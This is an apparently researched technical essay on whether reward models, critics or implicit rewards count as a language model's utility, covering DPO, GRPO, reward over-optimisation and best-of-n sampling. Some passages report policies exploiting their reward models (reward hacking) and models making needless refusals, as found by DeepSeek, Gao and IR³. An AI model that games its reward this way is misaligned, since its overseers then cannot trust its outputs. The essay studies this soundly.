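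The gaps also measure how reliably judges agree, not how much they care. Suppose 95% of judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only half notice a wrong drug dose. If the other half choose at random, 75% prefer the answer with the right dose. Bradley–Terry then gives the spelling mistake a gap of 2.9 and the dose a gap of 1.1. Any judge who understood the stakes would care more about the dose, and their choices between lotteries would show it.

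### The policy that training aims for

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence gives

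$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into $J$, the reference model cancels:

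$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy can't affect $\beta \log Z$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Moving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the exponent shows what this policy acts on:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

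The score that determines the odds of each answer is therefore $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and not $r$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.1. The reward model gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. The best policy then depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, low-reward answer | $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, high-reward answer | Probability of the low-reward answer |
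|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −1.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.0004 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the fully trained model gives the worse answer about three-quarters of the time. If a developer sets it to always produce its most probable answer, it gives the worse one every time. This happens even though training worked as intended and the reward model is correct.

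*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows where the extra term enters. In its formulation of PPO for language models, each token's reward is $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ of that token, and the reward model's score is added only at the last token. Training therefore also favors tokens that are likely under the reference model.

Using $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the utility instead would be strange. If two phrasings of the same answer have equal rewards but the reference model uses one 100 times as often, their utilities differ by 4.6 at $\beta = 1$, as if the model strongly preferred to sound like the reference model. The formula for the trained model's probabilities also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. On that reading, the extra term reflects old habits that training changed only to a limited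 extent, not something the model wants. Both readings give the same probabilities, so the probabilities can't be used to tell which is right.

### A reward computed from the policy

Anyone who has the trained model and the reference model can run the formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper calls the result the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

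The implicit reward leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$, training lowered the probability of the low-reward answer from 0.9 to 0.768, which gives it an implicit reward of −0.16. Training raised the other answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.232, which gives it an implicit reward of 0.84. The two implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, as do the reward model's scores for the two answers.

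The same paper turned this into a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the comparisons directly:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a DPO model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. A language model can therefore learn to favour the answers people prefer without a separate reward model, which makes it harder to argue that a reward model represents the trained model's utility function.

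The implicit reward looks like a better candidate because it is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it can't drift away from the policy as the CoinRun critic did. But it measures how much training changed each answer's probability, not how likely the model is to give that answer. At $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward ranks the second answer higher, even though the model gives the first 77% of the time. Dropping the reference model and using $\log \pi$ alone would give a number that always matches the model's choices. But $\log \pi$ would fit any policy, including one that picks words at random, so it would only redescribe the model's behaviour.

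The implicit reward also doesn't require that one model was trained from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that for nearly any two language models, the second is the optimal result of fine-tuning the first on some reward. They calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma model, made by Google, into a small Llama model, made by Meta, although Meta did not train Llama from Gemma. They then used this reward to score every token in the models' shared vocabulary as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored second from last, just above a formatting mark.

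Christian and colleagues had to adjust the formula to get those results. In the raw version, a junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 gets only 0.69. If we took the implicit reward literally as a utility, the best possible answer would be gibberish that neither model would ever write. The adjusted version multiplies each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing and the word's to 0.31.

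The two models' probabilities also don't determine the reward's scale, only the ratio of the reward to $\beta$. A reward gap of 1 with $\beta$ at 1 produces the same policy as a gap of 0.25 with $\beta$ at 0.25.

Splitting the implicit reward between tokens brings back a familiar problem with value functions. *From r to Q* proves that the logits of any language model are the optimal action values for some reward, where "optimal" allows for the randomness of the policy. With $V^*$ as the matching state value, the implicit reward of a token $a_t$ is

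$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The implicit reward is the original reward plus potential-based shaping. Suppose the possible answers to a question are "Yes." and "No.", with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model finds them equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model says "Yes" with a probability of 0.73, so the implicit reward is 0.38 for "Yes" and −0.62 for "No". The full stop has an implicit reward of 0 because both models are certain to produce it. The reward model gave its score at the full stop, but the implicit reward falls entirely on the word before it, where the outcome became predictable. Only the total for a complete answer reflects the original reward.

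### The same opinion in other words

An implicit reward also has to agree with the model's choices in new situations. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute the score from the network's internal activations through a single added layer. Both kinds used the same data, loss and starting language model.

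In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers rephrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. The implicit models had learned to score agreement higher in the trained wording and lower in almost any other wording.

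This happens because the two kinds of reward model learn differently. When training raises an explicit model's score for an answer, it also raises the scores of other answers with similar activations, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. An implicit reward can rise only if the model makes particular tokens more probable. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other tokens that could plausibly have appeared in the same place become less probable, and those often include the words of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data, in a simplified case with fixed activations and one-token answers.

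A milder version of this appeared with real preference data. Across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models generally did better than implicit ones on test answers that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better. The implicit models therefore depend much more on wording than the explicit ones do.

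Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit models picked the valid route over an invalid one in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more often than the explicit models. The implicit models never produced a valid route when asked to write one.

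The implicit reward can rank a valid route first even when the model almost never writes it. With $\beta$ at 1, training can produce a 2-point lead by making the valid route about 7.4 times as likely and leaving the probabilities of invalid routes unchanged. If the valid route's probability was one in a trillion, it is now 7.4 in a trillion, and the model will keep giving invalid routes. The ranking may still be correct, since a person can also recognise the right answer without being able to find it, but it is a poor guide to what the model will write.

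### Three kinds of failure

If a language model trained on a reward model gives bad answers, the reward model may or may not be to blame. Suppose people want correct answers, and the correct answers in the comparison data were usually long. After training, a chatbot gives people wrong answers. There are three explanations:

- **The reward model misstates human preferences.** It gives high scores to length, and the chatbot writes long, wrong answers that score well.
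- **The policy fails to maximise the reward model's score.** The chatbot's answers are wrong and also score badly, because training was too slow or too short or the penalty for drifting was too high.
- **The policy maximises something else that agreed with the score in training.** Answers with many headings always scored well, and the chatbot learned to produce headings. On a new kind of prompt it skilfully fills its answers with them, although the reward model now scores them low.

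If the reward model misstates people's preferences, it could still be the chatbot's utility, since the chatbot could be pursuing the score faithfully. If the chatbot fell short of the maximum score, we can't tell from that whether the reward model is its utility. If the chatbot competently pursues headings at the expense of the score, the reward model is not its utility.

### When the reward model is wrong

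The best-documented of these failures is a reward model that represents human preferences inaccurately. Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) measured this by using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's outputs, then trained policies on the smaller models. As a policy moved further from the reference model, its score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

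Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using a similar stand-in for the true score. They report that with long enough training on a learned reward model, the true score levels off early and may fall. One public reward model produced the largest gains in its own score for every language model they tried, but because it was inaccurate, the stand-in's score did not rise to match.

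Over-optimisation suggests that policies follow their reward model even where it departs from what people want. If a policy had learned the human preferences behind the comparisons, it would have stopped following the reward model when the two diverged. This is evidence that the reward model is a better candidate for the policy's utility than human preferences are. It doesn't test whether the policy would follow the score in unfamiliar situations, because the reward model scored the policy's answers throughout training and rewarded each step away from human preferences.

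Some errors in reward models come from the language model they were built on rather than from the comparisons. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some of that language model's leanings. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Gemma or Llama, score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. Two of the ten shared a developer and preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. For the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

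To measure this more systematically, they used a list of words that psychologists have sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "family"). On the positive questions, an average of five of the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The underlying language models' probabilities showed the same split, even before instruction training.

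Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a Chinese model family. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

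This makes it harder to show that a policy has taken on its reward model's preferences. Razin, Wang and colleagues, like many developers, built their reward models from the same language model that they trained as the policy. If the reward model and the policy both favour freedom, the policy may have learned this from the reward model, or both may have inherited it from the original language model. Christian and colleagues cite work by Sonia Murthy and colleagues, who found that the base model still influences language models after training on human feedback, as expected from the $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ term. A cleaner experiment would train a Llama policy on a Gemma-based reward model and check whether the policy's answers moved from freedom towards love.

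### When an accurate reward model teaches badly

A policy can also fall short because even a perfectly accurate reward model can give it too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues show that the speed of learning depends on *reward variance*, which is how much the scores differ between answers the policy is likely to give. As with the two levers, shrinking the gap between two equally likely answers from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the gradient from 0.25 to 0.025, even though the better answer still scores higher.

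Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, measures only how often the better answer scores higher. A reward model could rank all possible answers correctly and still give almost the same score to everything the policy tends to write, with large gaps only between answers the policy never gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit scales as the variance of the reward across the policy's answers to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit ten times longer. They also construct cases where training on a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while training on one that misranks nearly every pair improves the true reward quickly, because that model gives a very high score to one good answer.

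In their experiments, a strong public reward model stood in for people, and the policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They compared learned reward models with one that kept the stand-in's exact ranking but squeezed the gaps. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
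|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The stand-in itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The stand-in with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the stand-in did worse than training on a learned imitation of it. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The second correlation was negative partly because the comparison included a reward model designed to be accurate and slow. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, because a large difference in score between two answers doesn't help train a model that would never give either.

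More training would not remove the effect of squeezed reward gaps if $\beta$ stayed the same. In the two-answer example with $\beta$ at 0.25, the best policy gave the worse answer 14% of the time. If the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.1, the best policy gives the worse answer 86% of the time. Two reward models that agree on every comparison can therefore produce policies that usually make opposite choices, and neither policy's choices can be predicted from the ranking alone.

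### Recovering the reward from a model's answers

If a policy has taken on its reward model's preferences, we should be able to infer the reward from what the policy writes. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then fitted a new reward that had to score a non-toxic answer from the trained model above a toxic answer from the same model before this training.

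The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic continuation was 12.4% before any reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one.

The method nearly guarantees these results, so they are little evidence that the trained models had adopted the classifier's preference. The researchers chose non-toxic sentences for one side of each comparison and toxic ones for the other, so almost any reward fitted to those pairs would learn to detect toxicity. The problem is clear in the larger model, whose recovered reward was the more accurate of the two even though training had reduced its chance of a toxic continuation only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

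Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a method that doesn't specify in advance what the difference should be. They sample one answer from the trained model and several from the model as it was before, and train a network to give the highest score to the trained model's answer. If the policy is optimal, the odds that an answer came from the trained model are proportional to

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

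so the network that does this best has learned the reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. It amounts to estimating the implicit reward from samples, without access to either model's probabilities. And because the score comes from a separate network, it may depend less on exact wording.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on models with known faults, including excessive length and needless refusals. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and original rewards. Policies trained on the recovered reward performed about as well as the originals. They then broke the recovered reward into simpler features and looked for ones that were unusually active in answers known to exploit the reward model. This method identified such answers with a precision above 90%. These results are better evidence that training on a reward model moves a policy toward answers the reward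 model scores highly.

Both teams acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues recovered eight rewards that performed about equally well. Some heavily penalised toxic sentences, and others gave large bonuses to harmless ones. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests checking learned rewards against psychologists' models of how people infer each other's goals. That could help choose between rewards that fit equally well, but it would favour those a person would find natural, and a language model may have learned something stranger.

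The ambiguity matters most for a policy that has learned to pursue something other than the reward model's score. In the heading example, a reward for headings would fit the chatbot's training answers about as well as the reward model's score would. A correlation of 0.89 on familiar kinds of prompt could therefore arise whichever of the two the chatbot pursues. To tell which it is, researchers need prompts on which the reward model's score and its likely substitutes rank answers differently, which would serve the same purpose as displacing the coin.

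The rephrasing experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues comes close to testing this. In training, agreement always came with a particular wording, and the rephrased answers kept the agreement but changed the wording. The explicit reward model ranked these answers by agreement, while a language model trained directly on the same comparisons ranked them by wording, so the two disagreed about nearly every pair. But that language model was never trained on the explicit reward model, and the experiment measured how it ranked answers it was given, not what it wrote. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would try many phrasings and receive a score for each, which might teach it that wording doesn't matter, but only for the phrasings it tried.

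## What is left when the reward model and value head are removed?

Developers use several networks to fine-tune a language model with PPO, but users normally get only the fine-tuned model, called the policy. Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for this model alone, without the reward model that scored its answers or the value model that forecast those scores. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and either never save the value model or never release it.

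The remaining network turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. Some newer models never had a critic or a reward model.

### Training without a critic

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. The reward model also usually scores only the last token of an answer, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO requires only two copies of the language model in memory, the current policy and the reference model, while PPO also needs a value function.

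GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, and it also divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and gets it right only the first time, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely.

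If three of the four answers had been correct, each of those would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question. (The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. With the standard deviation that statisticians use for samples, 1.73 becomes 1.5.)

An advantage therefore measures how an answer's reward compares with the others in its group. Doubling all four rewards or adding 5 to each leaves the advantages unchanged, just as doing the same to a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But GRPO rescales each group separately. Rewards of 0.51, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a trivial difference on one question can change the model as much as a large difference on another. This means that advantages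 can't be used to compare outcomes across questions.

*DeepSeekMath* keeps the reward model. An old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a policy that has changed, so the paper also describes an iterative version of the method that continues training the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of the older data.

### Training without a reward model

*Tulu 3* (2024) removed the reward model instead. After an earlier stage of training on preferences, it based the reward on a program that checked whether the model had solved maths problems correctly and followed automatically verifiable instructions. This stage used PPO, so it still had a critic.

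DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a reward model or a value head. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program compared the model's final answers with known solutions or ran its code on test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and trained for 10,400 steps, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

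| Model | Reward model? | Critic? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3, when training on checked answers | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | No |

The reference model used to train R1-Zero is also little help in identifying R1-Zero's goals. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, so an implicit reward computed from the final reference model would reflect only the training since the last replacement.

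The training of R1 itself, DeepSeek's model for general use, was more complicated. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model also scored the reasoning. Another reward encouraged R1 to reason in one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. Anyone who wants to identify R1's utility with its reward must therefore choose among several rewards, and which ones applied depended on the kind of prompt.

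Some developers still train critics. *T1* describes a critic that is a second copy of a 122-billion-parameter language model, with the layer that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single value. The actor and critic take turns on the same chips. *EasyPPO* (2026) also trains a critic, for 9-billion-parameter models, and warms it up for 30 steps. Others have tried critics and dropped them. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started with PPO, found that the value network's predictions were unstable, and switched to GRPO.

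*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model even further removed from a reward. DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, without the usual reward model that outputs a number. It then trained a single model to match the probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the single model had written. This step replaced a reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. The model that people use therefore learned its final behaviour from the specialists' probabilities, although rewards had shaped the specialists.

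### The argument from absence

A simple argument suggests that a discarded network can't be a language model's utility:

1. If a number is a system's utility, the system chooses by means of it, so changing the number would change some of the system's choices.
2. A deployed language model chooses each token using only its own weights and the text so far.
3. The reward model and the critic are not among those weights.
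4. Changing or deleting them therefore changes none of the model's choices, so neither is its utility.

The second and third premises are factual, and the technical reports support them for the models described so far. They are harder to check for commercial products, because a company could run a scoring network behind its interface without telling anyone. The first premise is philosophical. It is one of the four conditions for a utility, and anyone who sees utility as a summary of choices will reject it.

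Even if this conclusion is right, the deployed model could still have a utility function, since training may have left something in its activations that ranks outcomes. The conclusion also applies only while the weights are fixed. If the developers start training again, the reward model will affect the model's later choices.

### Has the policy absorbed the reward model's ranking?

If training has made the policy prefer exactly the answers that the reward model scored highly, the deleted reward model still describes the policy's choices. For anyone who sees utility as a summary of choices, that would be enough to make it the policy's utility function.

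The policy usually absorbs the reward model only partly. With the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, even the best policy still depends partly on that model, and developers sometimes stop training early on purpose. In the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward models.

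Liu and colleagues used PPO to train a language model to continue negative text in a positive way. The finished policy succeeded 52.44% of the time on its own. When they used the value model from the same training run to search for better continuations, the success rate rose to 86.72%. In the opposite task, continuing positive text in a negative way, it rose from 65.28% to 91.09%. A policy that had fully absorbed what its training rewarded would have gained much less from this search.

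Some of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than from information the policy lacked. A person may play better chess with more time to think without wanting anything new. But even then, the policy's unaided choices don't match the ranking, and a summary has to describe those choices.

R1-Zero raises another problem for this reply. Its policy may have absorbed a preference for correct answers from the program that checked them, much as InstructGPT may have absorbed preferences from a reward model. If absorption makes the reward model a utility function, then by the same reasoning the checking program is one too, as is any other function that ranks the answers the same way. The reply is then a claim about a ranking, which could have come from a network, a program or a human grader.

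### Does the history of training matter?

The other reply comes from teleological theories of content in the philosophy of mind, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s. On these theories, what an inner state represents depends on its history of selection. For example, a frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies past. According to one version of the theory, the nerve signal that triggers the snap represents food, because frogs with this signal survived by catching food. The signal still represents food when the frog snaps at a lead pellet, which is why we can call the snap a mistake.

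A state inside a frog can get its function from natural selection, even though natural selection is not inside the frog. Similarly, a state inside a language model might count as a desire for high-scoring answers because training strengthened it for producing them. Deleting the reward model would not change this, because the state would still have the same training history.

The reply is plausible, but it gives the reward model a different role. In the frog, the nerve signal represents food, and its evolutionary past only determines what the signal is about. The reward model corresponds to the environment in which the frogs evolved. It could help explain what a language model desires without being the desire. The language model would also need a state that works like a desire, and knowing how developers trained the model does not establish that it has one.

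The agent's training history also gives more support for treating the reward as its utility function than for treating the critic as one. In *T1*, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, so the critic is only a baseline and the reward determines which behaviours training reinforces.

An old objection to teleological theories also applies to neural networks. In the frog's ancestral pond, small dark flying things were nearly always food, so selection alone can't establish whether the frog's signal represents food or small dark flying things. The coin and the wall in CoinRun pose the same problem. A defender of the theory could choose the coin, because touching it earned the reward, and say that the agent wants the coin and makes a mistake when it runs past. This is consistent, but anyone who used that utility to predict the agent's behaviour would wrongly expect it to stop for the coin.

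Two language models could have identical weights even if one was trained on a reward and the other was trained to match the first one's probabilities. They would give the same answers to every prompt. A teleological theory might still assign them different desires, unless copying passes on content in the way that inheritance does. This difference in history can matter to a philosopher who wants to know what the models' states mean, but it doesn't change what either model will do next.

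### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems keep their scorer. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer without changing the language model's weights.

To see how far this moves the system from the original model, arrange all possible answers from the lowest score to the highest along a line from 0 to 1, giving each answer a length equal to its probability. Sampling an answer is like picking a random point on the line. The best of $n$ answers is the largest of $n$ random points, which has a probability density of $n u^{n-1}$ at position $u$. If every individual answer is very unlikely, the KL divergence from the original model is

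$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many researchers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, no matter how many answers it writes.

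The bound applies to any reward model, because the reward model can only choose among answers that the language model generates. Suppose the language model gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. With $n = 16$, all 16 attempts are bad with probability $0.9^{16}$, or 18.5%, and the system then returns the bad answer. More generally, best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single attempt.

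The reward model meets more of the conditions for a utility here than it does in ordinary fine-tuning. It ranks answers to a prompt, it is present in the deployed system, and editing its scores would immediately change the system's choices. Only the order of the scores matters, so shrinking the gaps between them would have no effect, although it greatly slowed training in experiments by Razin, Wang and colleagues.

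In best-of-n, the language model generates several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The system sometimes returns a bad answer because the language model generated no good one, even though the reward model would have scored a good one higher. The system can still have preferences, since it can only choose among the answers generated. If the reward model's ranking is a utility function for anything, it is one for the two models together, because the language model alone still gives the bad answer 90% of the time.

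*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant of best-of-$n$ sampling that shows the difference between the system and the network. The variant also samples $n$ answers, but it picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\lambda$ controls the randomness. As $n$ grows, the results approach those of the policy that fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims for, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The remaining divergence shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, this divergence is at most about 0.017 nats with 16 answers.

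A language model that was never fine-tuned but uses a reward model to score its outputs can therefore behave almost the same as a perfectly fine-tuned model without one. If a utility function is a summary of a system's choices, the two systems have nearly the same one. If it is an internal cause of those choices, the first system has it in the reward model, and the second has it somewhere in the language model's weights or not at all. The difference would matter in practice on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where the first system would still use the reward model and the second would have to rely on what it had learned.

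### Bringing back the value model

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' method uses the value model while the policy is still generating the answer. Before choosing each token, the method runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, in which the policy proposes tokens and the value model evaluates the unfinished text. In one example, the prompt was a remark about trying to fix one dangerous situation with another. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative continuation. After the search, the most likely word was "person", and the continuation was positive.

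The method also helped in other tasks:

- **Toxicity:** the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations fell by 34%.
- **Background knowledge:** the model wrote statements to help another model answer common-sense questions. They had raised that model's accuracy by 3.62 percentage points before, and now raised it by 4.04, which Liu and colleagues report as a 12% improvement.
- **Chatbots:** human judges preferred the answers from the search, with a win rate 5 percentage points higher.

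Judges also found that the search made the sentiment continuations less relevant to the topic, so the higher-scoring text was not better in every respect.

Using the value model to pick the best of 50 finished continuations barely changed the sentiment results. About half of the policy's continuations were already positive, so an accurate scorer should nearly always have found a positive one among 50. This suggests that the value model was poor at ranking finished text. But during the search, the reward model worked less well than the value model, probably because it had learned to score only complete answers.

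The value model influences the choice here, but it is still better understood as a forecast. When the search reaches the end of a text, it uses the actual reward instead of the value model's estimate. The system as a whole therefore optimizes for the reward, as far as its search allows, and the value model helps it look ahead. Running 50 simulations per token makes the method 100 times slower than ordinary sampling, by a simple estimate.

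*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) scores blocks of text instead of single tokens. Its value model has 1.5 billion parameters and can guide reasoning models with up to 14 billion. With the same amount of computation, the search outperformed both best-of-n and taking the most common answer. The researchers trained the value model only on solutions completed by a small model, so it estimates how well that small model would finish a solution that a larger one is writing. The estimate can still usefully guide the larger model, but it would be odd to say that the larger model wants whatever would help the small one succeed. The researchers warn that the guidance may get worse as newer models write in ways that the value model has not seen.

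DeepSeek had less success with a similar idea. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of the R1 report described an early attempt at search guided by a value model. The developers abandoned it because the value model was so hard to train that the language model could not keep improving through search.

### Models that grade their own answers

Some developers have merged the scorer with the policy. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own reward model. It evaluates answers against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) likewise trained one model both to solve problems and to check its own solutions.

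*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, turns such judgments into a score. A copy of the model compares the model's lines of reasoning in pairs, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each line of reasoning is scored by its average, so two wins and a tie give 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Training adds this score, multiplied by a constant, to the reward for a correct answer.

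These scores have no fixed scale. Each comparison splits one point, so the average in a group is always 0.5 if the judge is consistent. The model could get much better at reasoning without raising that average. The judge's standards may also shift, because it shares the model's weights. In both respects, the self-assigned score is less like a utility than an ordinary reward model's score is.

The argument from absence doesn't apply to these models, because deleting the judge would mean deleting the model. But a judge can be present without taking part in a choice. For example, DeepSeek-V4 can answer a user's question without grading its answer. In that case, its ability to judge essays has no more direct influence on the answer than an unrelated skill such as translating Greek.

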